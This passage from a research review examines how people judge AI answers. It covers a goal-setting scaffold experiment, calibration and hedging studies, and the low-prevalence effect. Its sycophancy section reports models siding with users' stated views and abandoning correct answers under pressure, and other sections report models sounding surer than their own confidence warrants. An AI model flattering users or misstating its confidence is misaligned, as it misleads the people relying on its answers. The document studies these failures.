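| Minutes spent | 27.8 | 16.4 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Prompt quality (0–39) | – | – | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| Recalled a topic after three days | 64.6% | 45.6% | 54.4% | 38.0% |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Helpfulness of the AI (1–5) | 4.4 | 4.8 | – | – |
| Feeling of control (1–5) | 3.8 | 4.1 | – | – |

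The evidence that the scaffold helped is fairly good, since both the human raters and the AI judge scored it higher on both briefs. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the raters' scores showed a much larger one. They scored 107 of the briefs with the formatting left in, and put the scaffold group ahead by 0.44 points on the first brief and 0.43 on the second. On the same 107 briefs, the AI judge's scores showed gaps of only 0.07 points, which could be due to chance. Agreement between the two sets of scores was modest (0.46 on a scale where 1 means identical scores), partly because the AI judge used a narrower range of marks. They also differed on what had improved, with the raters' biggest gain on the first brief being 1.2 points for feasibility, where the AI judge's scores showed almost no gain. The raters may have recognised practical plans that the AI judge scored too low, or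 headings may have made the plans easier for them to find.

The scaffold group also spent eleven minutes (70%) longer than the control group on the first brief. The researchers adjusted for time and found the same advantage in quality. But the scaffold caused the extra time, so this adjustment can't show how well the control group would have done if told to plan for eleven more minutes. The two groups spent almost the same amount of time on the second brief, so time is a poor explanation for the advantage that remained.

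A better explanation is that participants had learned to write better prompts. GPT-5.4 scored everything they typed to the chatbot during the second task on how clearly it stated the goal and how well it divided up the work. The group that had used the scaffold averaged 14.4 out of 39, and the control group averaged 11.1. Both averages are low because anyone who pasted in much of the task's wording got zero, as 37% of the scaffold group and 44% of the control group did. Without those participants, the averages are about 22.8 and 19.7, so the scaffold group also wrote better prompts when they used their own words. But the second task followed in the same session, so the experiment can't show whether the habit would last a week.

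### Memory and judgement

Three days later, the researchers asked participants what each of their briefs had been about. In the scaffold group, 64.6% answered correctly about the first brief, compared with 45.6% in the control group.

This result is weaker than the one for quality. Only 159 people answered, about half the sample. Nearly the same proportion returned in both groups, so dropouts alone probably didn't create the difference. But the estimate is very imprecise, since the odds of remembering the first topic could have been anywhere from 1.2 to 21 times as high with the scaffold. The result for the second brief (54.4% against 38.0%) adds less than it seems to, because the researchers accepted either topic as an answer to either question in case people mixed up the order. Someone who remembered only the first topic could therefore get credit for both. Naming a topic also requires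 far less than remembering an argument. The researchers did ask people to write down everything they could recall of each proposal, but they report no results from those questions.

None of these measures shows whether a clearer goal helped participants judge the AI's output. The briefs could have improved because GPT-5.3 received better instructions, even if participants accepted whatever it produced. The scaffold group did not report checking more closely than the control group. When asked whether they had checked that the essay met the task's requirements, the scaffold group averaged 4.45 out of 5 and the control group 4.58, a difference that could be due to chance. Researchers could test judgement directly by planting an omission in the drafts, such as a missing budget, and counting how many people in each group noticed it.

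The researchers also didn't preregister the study, so outsiders can't compare the analyses they report with the ones they planned. Because the scaffold combined questions about goals with a breakdown of the task, the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped. No group was given a fixed list of questions, which might have worked nearly as well.

### Why people may dislike support that helps them

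Participants who used the scaffold wrote better briefs but rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control of it. Kewenig and colleagues explain that users feel the effort straight away, while the benefit comes only when the work is done, and users often can't see it without comparing their work with other people's. They point to similar gaps among students in active-learning classes, who learn more but feel that they have learned less, and among experienced software developers in a 2025 study, who believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

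Participants also noticed only part of what they had gained. Those with the scaffold rated themselves much higher on breaking the task into steps (4.03 against 3.24 out of 5), but not reliably higher on setting specific goals, although their later prompts stated goals more clearly. The researchers suggest that people can look back at a list of steps, whereas having a clearer goal may just feel like knowing what they want.

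The lower ratings may also have been reasonable. Eleven minutes is a lot of time for a gain of less than a tenth of a point on the AI judge's scoring. Kewenig and colleagues call the extra effort "productive friction" and compare it to "desirable difficulties", the kinds of effort that make studying less pleasant but more effective. Their workload results only partly fit this comparison. Participants with the scaffold felt more rushed and frustrated, and found prompting the AI more demanding, but their ratings of how mentally demanding the writing itself was didn't differ reliably from the control group's. Much of the added load seems to have come from operating the tool, so a quicker version might keep the benefit with less annoyance.

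The experiment also doesn't show that people would reject the scaffold. Participants gave their ratings after the first brief, when each had used only one of the two interfaces, which they hadn't chosen, and a score of 4.4 out of 5 is high. In the study by Drosos and colleagues, where everyone tried both versions, most participants preferred the generated options even though they found them slightly more demanding than the fixed menu. But many people will take the easiest route when left to themselves. Across both of Kewenig and colleagues' groups, 40% of participants pasted the task's wording into the chat for the second brief, despite a cash bonus for the best work.

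The loss of control is harder to explain, because similar tools have had the opposite effect. Drosos and colleagues' participants felt more in control with generated options than with a fixed menu. In *PromptCanvas* (2025) and *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026), users of generated sliders, menus and similar controls also reported a greater sense of control. Timing may explain the difference. Drosos and colleagues' system answers immediately, using options it has preselected, and users can then change the answer with each click. With the scaffold, people had to fill in two panels before they saw any of the draft, and they had little extra control afterwards. Some participants complained about having to specify everything up front, and others wanted ways to revise the draft, such as locking sentences they liked. Kewenig and colleagues therefore suggest explaining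 the choices users have to make and spreading the questions throughout the drafting process, though they haven't tested either change.

There is evidence that the scaffold improved people's work, but not that OnGoal's coloured marks did. The marks made people more satisfied with replies that may have been no better, so designers who go by satisfaction ratings would probably keep the marks and remove the scaffold. Ratings can mislead in the same way about features that make users stop and think before accepting AI output. Ratings still matter because people will avoid a tool they dislike if they can, but they can't replace a record of how long the work took and an assessment of it by someone who doesn't know which tool produced it.

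Designers could also make the benefit of answering these questions easier to see. The analyst's chatbot might show her two short outlines, one based on her original request and one based on the goals she has since specified. If only the second deals with rents, she can see how the questions helped. If the two are similar, she has good reason to skip the questions next time.

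## How people judge whether an AI answer is correct

With a clear goal, the analyst knows what her brief should cover, but not whether its paragraph on the council's legal powers is true. She knows little law, so she has to judge by cues, which are visible features that stand in for the accuracy she can't observe directly. She can see how well the paragraph reads, how long and detailed it is, how sure it sounds and whether it fits what she already thought. She may also remember how the chatbot did on other questions. A cue helps her only if it differs between right and wrong answers.

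Wrong AI answers often match right ones in tone and fluency, as *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out. But people usually need some understanding of a subject to write well about it, and readers carry this expectation over to chatbots. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression that coherent, responsive language comes from a mind that understands, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. The paper proposes this concept but doesn't test it. Good prose may raise the analyst's confidence in everything the chatbot writes without helping her identify which paragraph to check.

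### What 301 people made of AI explanations

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people judge AI answers in two experiments published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They recruited 301 people in the United States, most of whom had no specialist knowledge of the questions. Each participant read 40 questions, each with an AI system's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test for AI models covering high-school to professional subjects, with answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2. Others saw trivia questions with short answers from GPT-4o mini.

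The researchers also recorded the model's confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability it assigned to "true".

In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations that the models produced by default.

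| Model and questions | Answers right | AUC, model confidence | AUC, user confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Given one right answer and one wrong one, users would pick the right one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Choosing the answer with the higher model confidence would succeed at least 75% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. The models' probabilities held a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but users got little of it from the explanations. The calibration gap, the matching difference in calibration error, also favoured the models in all three comparisons. On the multiple-choice questions, users' errors came mainly from overconfidence.

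Participants who thought they knew a topic judged the answers no better than those who didn't. With GPT-3.5, participants who rated their expertise above 50% had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Length and tone

In the second experiment, another 179 participants saw nine versions of the explanations, combining three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure", "sure") with three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest explanations gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

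Participants became more confident as explanations got longer, but they did not seem to get better at spotting mistakes. Their AUC, a measure of that ability, averaged 0.54 with hundred-word explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the researchers' analysis favours no real difference between the two.

The length of an AI's explanation may affect how well people examine its reasoning. Friedman and Zhu (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 people critical-thinking problems with AI explanations of varying length. When the explanation was wrong, participants did better with medium-length ones than with short or long ones. Perhaps a short explanation offers too little to check and a long one makes the mistake harder to find. With only 24 participants, the result needs to be replicated before anyone bases a design on it.

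Tone also had a strong effect. Participants gave the lowest probabilities after "I am not sure", higher ones after "I am somewhat sure", and the highest after "I am sure". The wording carried no information in this experiment, because each question appeared about equally often in every version, regardless of the model's confidence. This may be why users' AUC was lower here than in the first experiment. Relying on tone is reasonable when the wording does carry information.

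Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording followed the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match, with "I am not sure" paired with low confidence and "I am sure" with high confidence. Both gaps were narrower in these ratings than with default explanations. However, no participant used a system whose wording always matched its confidence. People who did might learn to rely on its tone even more, or might stop noticing phrases they had read many times.

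Better estimates didn't lead to better answers, because most participants knew too little to improve on an answer they doubted. On multiple-choice questions, participants chose the AI's answer 82% of the time, and their accuracy was almost the same as the models' own (51% with GPT-3.5 and 45% with PaLM2). The analyst is better placed because she can ask the council's lawyer if she learns that the legal paragraph is doubtful.

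Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why models explain doubtful answers so confidently. Developers train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Alternatively, a model that has already produced an answer may then produce text that makes that answer seem likely. The experiments don't test either idea.

### Were the participants really overconfident?

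The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence evenly, so the models were unsure about many of them. This is why GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 were right only about half the time. A participant who had found chatbots right about 80% of the time on her usual questions might reasonably have given 80% to every answer. She would then look 25 points overconfident with GPT-3.5. Some of the calibration gap may therefore come from the choice of questions.

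This objection applies less to the discrimination result. Lowering every participant's ratings by 25 points would not have changed the AUC, because it depends only on which answers get higher ratings than others. The choice of questions could still have affected the result, because hard questions tend to lower the AUC and these were hard for people without specialist knowledge. It also determined how widely the models' confidence varied, which affects their AUC.

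Later work suggests that the models' figures were typical. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies of factual questions and finds that models' confidence signals usually have AUCs between 0.70 and 0.85. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance, before it solved them and 0.79 afterwards. Even signals in the usual range are imperfect. In a simulation with an AUC of 0.71, a system that was wrong 25% of the time could cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but it also had to withhold 52% of its right answers.

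The closest later test of users is an experiment by Palod and colleagues. They had DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, answer mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. High-school graduates each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Those who saw only the problem and the answer judged 53.8% correctly, compared with 56.2% to 60.4% in groups that also saw some form of reasoning or explanation. Guessing would give 50%, so these people did about as badly as those who had judged GPT-3.5. The differences between the groups are too small to interpret with 25 people in each.

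Feeling that they understood an answer was a weak sign to participants that it was correct. They accepted 86.7% of the model's answers when they found its reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. The published figures imply that about 55% of the answers with helpful reasoning were right, compared with 44% of the others, so participants treated helpful reasoning as much stronger evidence than it was.

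Knowing the solution to the particular problem seems to have helped much more. Among participants who saw only the answer, 80% of judgements were correct when they said they knew the solution, and about 47% were correct when they said they didn't. When they said they knew it, they had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, so they could compare the two. This needn't conflict with the finding that self-rated expertise made no difference, because someone can know a lot about physics and still be unable to solve a particular problem.

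Newer models could also make users better calibrated without improving their judgement. A person who is 90% sure of every answer is overconfident about a model that is right half the time, but perfectly calibrated about one that is right 90% of the time.

### Agreement with what the user already thinks

If the analyst already believes that the council can cap rentals, a paragraph that agrees with her will probably make her surer. *What's the Difference?* (2026), on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, describes earlier work in which AI advice raised people's certainty more when it agreed with their first judgement. This is usually discussed as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. But agreement with what one already believes can also be a good cue that an answer is correct.

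Suppose the analyst is right about 60% of yes-or-no questions on housing law, the chatbot is right about 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right 48% of the time and both wrong 8% of the time, so when they agree, the answer is right in 48 cases out of 56, or 86%. When they disagree, the chatbot is right only 73% of the time, so she should be more confident in its answer when they agree.

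The calculation fails if her own view is no better than a guess, because agreement is then no evidence that the answer is right. It also fails if the chatbot's answer depends on her view. If she mentions her view in the prompt and the chatbot repeats it, the answer is right only as often as she is, 60% of the time, but she will feel more confident than before.

Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people depend on prior knowledge when an AI argues with them. An assistant arguing for the truth was reliably more persuasive than one arguing for a falsehood only when participants were already very confident in their first answer.

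### Sycophantic answers

Developers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, an "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy first while remaining respectful, one was instructed to be mildly sycophantic, and one strongly sycophantic. Even the version with no special instructions sided with a user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of questions where 50% would be neutral.

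All four versions did about equally well on neutral knowledge questions. But when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic one and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the versions. On average, they rated their trust in the objective version 3.73 out of 5 and in the ordinary one 4.26. They trusted the two sycophantic versions no more than the ordinary one. They also found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. Participants became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one.

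The experiment shows that people can give higher trust ratings to a model that gives way more easily, but not that they trust wrong answers more than right ones. The policy questions had no correct answers, and the accuracy figures come from separate tests that participants never saw. The instructions also changed the models' manner as well as how readily they agreed, so people may have disliked a cold tone rather than disagreement. A second experiment, in which 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, found no reliable difference in the quality of the final emails.

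Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) asked about personal conflicts and rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than other replies. They also rated the sycophantic models as more trustworthy, according to *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review by Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026). In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), about 1,000 people read accounts of conflicts at work or in private life, with replies that ranged from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence rose with the amount of validation up to a point, then fell.

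The limit may explain why making GPT-5.4-mini more sycophantic didn't increase people's trust in it, since the ordinary version was already very agreeable. But people may not notice sycophancy when they use a chatbot for real work. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners debugged machine-learning programs with a chatbot's help. Those who used a highly sycophantic version relied on it too much and did poorly, yet most users didn't notice the sycophancy. Warning people about sycophancy may not reduce its influence either, according to the title of another study, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026).

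A sycophantic model can still be better than no help. Riva and colleagues describe a study of 1,500 people making economic decisions. A measurably sycophantic model improved participants' accuracy on questions with objective answers, but they found it less useful when the researchers made it more sycophantic. The analyst can make the model's agreement more informative by asking what powers the council has without first saying what she believes.

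### What one answer suggests about the next

The analyst has checked the claim that a cap in another city cut rents by 8% and found it correct. She now has to decide whether to trust the legal paragraph more. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies this kind of inference. It uses the term "human generalization function" for how a person's belief about a model's chance of answering one question correctly changes after she sees it answer a different one.

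Researchers measured how seeing an AI model's answer to one question changes people's expectations about another. They asked people how likely the model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. For most random pairs of questions, nobody changed their mind, so the researchers used a small language model, BERT, to look for pairs where people would. They collected 18,972 examples across 79 kinds of task.

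People's inferences were fairly predictable. Given the text of both questions and whether the first answer was right, BERT predicted which pairs of questions would change people's beliefs with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. It also predicted more changes of mind after wrong answers than after right ones. For example, a wrong answer to a simple question about colour lowered people's faith in a model's chemistry, while a correct one did little to raise it.

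People judge an AI's abilities as they would a person's, by generalizing from one answer to others. A person who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly do simple sums, but the same inference can fail for language models. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, solved an economics problem about saving and spending but failed at basic arithmetic. It also correctly tracked two football players swapping positions, then got a nearly identical question wrong. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer had become more confident that the model would get the other question right.

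A better model can therefore do worse on the questions people choose to give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not easier single-variable calculus. A user tries both, then gives the first only arithmetic and trusts the second with all mathematics. The first answers all the questions she gives it correctly. If she divides her questions for the second equally among arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, it gets a third of them wrong, although it can answer everything the first can.

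To test real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations fitted each model's answers:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

In this formula, y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the probability people would give to the model being right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. The scores are averages, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With α at 1, which suits someone who uses the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest of eight models, at 0.569. With α at 99, which suits someone who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest.

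The figures do show a reversal, but it is tiny. At the strictest setting, scores ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. The score at that setting depends almost entirely on how much people doubt wrong answers, so these figures imply that people would give a wrong answer a better than 60% chance of being right, whichever model produced it. Also, BERT predicted these beliefs from a single earlier answer, and the models tested are long out of date. The experiment is good evidence that people generalize in predictable ways and that this can mislead them, but weak evidence that stronger models mislead them more.

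Newer systems still have uneven abilities. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes a "jagged frontier", where AI fails at some tasks people find easy and succeeds at others they find hard. It also cites Raux and Dreyfuss, who found that people lower their estimate of a system's accuracy more after a mistake on an easy task than after one on a hard task. If the chatbot gets a street name wrong, the analyst may lose faith in a sound legal paragraph.

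### Why rare errors may be harder to catch

As models improve, the analyst will meet fewer mistakes and may become more likely to miss each one. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it in visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. When targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained people can miss at least 40% of them, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Experts show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers slipped test cases into the normal work of a breast-screening practice, where about 1% of scans then showed cancer. Radiologists missed more cancers there than in a laboratory session where cancers were common.

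Part of the effect is sensible. Suppose the analyst feels a slight doubt about 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, a doubtful answer has a 75% chance of being wrong, and she should check it. If only 5% are wrong, a doubtful answer has a 14% chance of being wrong, and she may reasonably let it go. If she checks every doubtful answer among 100 from the worse model, she catches 30 of its 50 errors and misses 20. If she ignores her doubts about 100 answers from the better model, she misses all five of its errors, which still leaves her with fewer than before. But a 14% chance of error is worth checking when the answer makes a legal claim that could land the council in court.

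People may also look less carefully. In an experiment in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, a simulated AI aid drew boxes around letters that it marked as targets. When the aid was more accurate, participants did better overall but were more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter, apparently because they had stopped examining what was inside. In a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, although overall they gave its predictions too little weight.

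Evidence from generative AI is less direct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in hidden ways. They were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and some misread evidence of the defect. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues likewise found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) that people who reviewed an agent's steps missed small but important errors. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

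In both studies the errors were hard to see, so people may have missed them for that reason rather than because they were rare. Anthis and colleagues varied how often an AI made mistakes, using diagrams with error rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, but they measured how willing their 577 participants were to use the AI, not how many mistakes the participants caught. The low-prevalence effect probably extends to AI-written text, since the simulated aid produced a very similar effect, but its size there is unknown. The effect is also hard to reduce. One team tried seven remedies in visual search, and only one helped people find more of the rare targets. It used short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also led them to report more targets that weren't there.

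## Adding uncertainty, explanations and sources to answers

People learn little about an answer's accuracy from the way it reads, so designers have tried adding better cues, such as a statement of the model's confidence, the reasons for the answer, or links to sources. Suppose the analyst's chatbot begins its paragraph on the council's legal powers with "I'm not sure, but". Those words help her only if four conditions are met. The model must have usable information about which of its answers are wrong, and its wording must reflect that information. The analyst must take the phrase as a warning about this paragraph rather than as modesty or legal caution. She must then respond usefully, for example by asking the council's lawyer.

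*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) divides the problem in much the same way and tests all four links on one task. A human helper sees a target pattern of four puzzle pieces. An AI worker sees 24 similar-looking pieces but not the target, and has to use the helper's descriptions to pick the right ones. If the helper asks for the pink piece and there are several, the worker should ask which one.

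### Does the model have information about its errors?

On factual questions, as reported above, models' confidence usually has an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85. It did worse in the puzzle, where Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 how likely each piece was to be the one the helper meant. The probability it stated for the piece it had placed had an AUC of 0.65. The model's internal probabilities for the words naming the piece separated right placements from wrong ones about as well (0.64), but they averaged 97% when only 53% of the placements were right. Calibration error was 0.44 for the internal probabilities and 0.15 for the stated ones. The puzzle is an exception to the pattern Steyvers and Peters report, in which studies consistently find that internal probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than confidence put into words.

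A model's confidence may also reveal some kinds of mistake but not others. As the researchers made the helper's instructions vaguer, errors rose from 0% to 77% and the model's uncertainty rose too. When they added pieces that resembled the target, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but uncertainty barely changed. The model often chose a single look-alike almost as confidently as it had chosen the right piece. A chatbot that mixes up two similar housing laws could go wrong in the same way, and its confidence would not warn the analyst.

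Better reasoning doesn't necessarily make models better at judging their own answers. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) survey this research in *Metacognition in LLMs* and describe models' ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones as generally weak to moderate. They cite one study in which long chains of reasoning improved models' performance but worsened their self-assessments, and another in which reasoning models predicted their own success no better than other models did.

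### From the model's confidence to its words

A model's words are faithful if they match its own confidence. This is different from calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy. If a model assigns a 90% probability to an answer and calls it "very likely", its words are faithful, even if such answers are right only 60% of the time.

Liu and colleagues report that leading models mostly fail to be faithful, even with specialised prompts or existing calibration methods. Telling the model in a prompt that it had good metacognition did help, as did rewarding accurate self-assessment during training. The survey's authors ran several of these studies, so the remedies need independent testing.

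Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that models systematically failed to convey their uncertainty, which led people to rely too much on wrong answers. Steyvers and Peters suggest that one reason may be training on people's preferences, which teaches models to sound sure because people tend to give lower ratings to responses that express doubt.

In the puzzle, the models rarely expressed uncertainty to the helper. With the pieces shown as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and the newer GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. All three used general hedges less than 1% of the time. GPT-5's questions were fairly well aimed, coming on 22% of the turns where the original AI worker had chosen wrongly and 11% of those where the worker had chosen correctly.

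### How people read "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from September 2023 in which 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, the fourth had no AI, and everyone could search the web. The researchers took the answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") on half of the answers, and another saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

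The AI made people less accurate when it didn't hedge. They answered 64% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for people without AI. When the AI was wrong, they answered only 33% correctly, compared with 65% without AI. First-person hedges raised overall accuracy to 73%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 68%, a gain that could be due to chance.

| Participants' accuracy | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
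|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

(Poelitz and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that hedges don't improve accuracy, but first-person hedges did.)

Randomly placed hedges could help, even though they didn't indicate which answers were wrong, because they prompted some people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

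Hedges placed at random would do less good with a more accurate AI. A first-person hedge lowered users' accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same size, random first-person hedges would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 57%. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, so both figures are rough, but they suggest that a fairly accurate chatbot needs to hedge mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

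Most people seem to have read the hedges as intended. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people who had seen hedges said it could not answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was trying to seem human or avoid blame. People who saw first-person hedges were more likely to attribute the uncertainty to the system's own limitations (21% against 7%) and were less willing to use the system in future.

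People also infer an AI's confidence when it doesn't state it. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports that people tend to overestimate the AI's confidence, and that a fast answer can strengthen this impression. Telling people the system's overall accuracy seemed to prevent the error.

### Confidence that is too high or too low

When an AI's confidence is shown as a number, researchers can misstate it by an exact amount. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people which of three cities a photo showed. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion and its stated confidence as a percentage, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence differed by group.

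| AI's average stated confidence | Took the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of ten points in the AI's confidence, in either direction, removed roughly 40% of the benefit. People followed more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more right advice from the underconfident one. Yet the three groups reported about the same trust in the AI. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI noticed that its confidence was too high, and only 12 of the 42 with the underconfident one noticed that it was too low.

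They had little chance of noticing, because the researchers didn't tell them which answers were right. Even if they had known, a ten-point error is hard to spot. Over twenty photos, an AI with 80% confidence should get sixteen right, and this one would typically get fourteen. A difference that small often arises by luck.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI then described its confidence correctly. People with the overconfident AI followed less wrong advice than those in the first experiment but rejected more right advice, and their final accuracy was no better. Average trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, though the predictions were just as good. People seem to have taken its inaccurate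 confidence percentages as a sign that its answers were worse.

Correcting the percentages before anyone sees them would probably be better. If a developer finds that answers given with 80% confidence are right only 70% of the time, the interface can display 70% instead. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that developers can often repair calibration afterwards, but usually have to change the model itself to improve its discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

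### Aiming the warning

Poelitz and colleagues tested how well-placed and badly placed hedges affect people's decisions. They asked 210 people in Britain to take the helper's role, read recorded exchanges from the puzzle, and decide whether to accept each move. GPT-4.1 had chosen the right piece in only 36% of the exchanges.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
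|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Message, description, and hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| Message, description, and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

When people saw only the original message, they accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. Well-placed hedges helped them about as much as seeing the board did. But the researchers could place those hedges only because they already knew which moves were wrong, so the result shows how much a nearly ideal signal could help.

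Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty were much less useful. Compared with the description alone, they reduced acceptance of right moves by 18 points and of wrong moves by 7, though with about 42 people per group both changes could be due to chance. Participants took both kinds of hedge seriously and thought the AI sounded equally unsure with either. The model's own hedges were less useful because its stated confidence predicted its errors no better than chance on the moves used in this study (an AUC of 0.50). People will therefore act on hedges that contain almost no information, but the study can't show how they would respond to a model with an AUC of 0.75.

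### Numbers, phrases, highlights and abstention

Numbers are precise, so developers can test and correct them. But Kim and colleagues note that even experts often misinterpret them, and that people tend to find phrases more natural. Phrases are vaguer, so one reader may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 90%, although Steyvers and Peters report that models interpret such words much as people do on average.

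A highlight can also show where the problem is. A hedge at the top of a two-page brief would leave the analyst with both pages to check, whereas a coloured sentence would show her where to start. Early studies of highlighting in computer code and search results were encouraging. But *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) concludes from research on highlights and hedges that only some kinds of uncertainty information help. Whether a highlight helps may depend largely on the kind of uncertainty it marks. A model can give "a third" and "33%" similar probabilities even when the fact itself is not uncertain, and colouring those words would waste the analyst's time.

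With abstention, the system declines to answer, so the user doesn't have to decide whether to accept a doubtful answer. But she also misses correct answers, more than half of them in the simulation described earlier. A clarifying question has less of a downside, provided she can answer it. The analyst can tell the chatbot which city she means, but not what the law says. None of these studies compared all four formats with the same model and task, so there is no good basis for ranking the formats.

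### When a less accurate model is more useful

People tend to trust confident AI advice more, even when it is poor. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, therefore argue that discrimination is central to deciding when to trust an AI. It can even matter more than accuracy. Suppose the analyst has 100 yes-or-no questions and would get 70 right by herself. Chatbot A is more accurate than chatbot B but sounds equally sure of every answer.

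| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" answers | 100, of which 80 right | 60, of which 57 right |
| "Unsure" answers | None | 40, of which 18 right |
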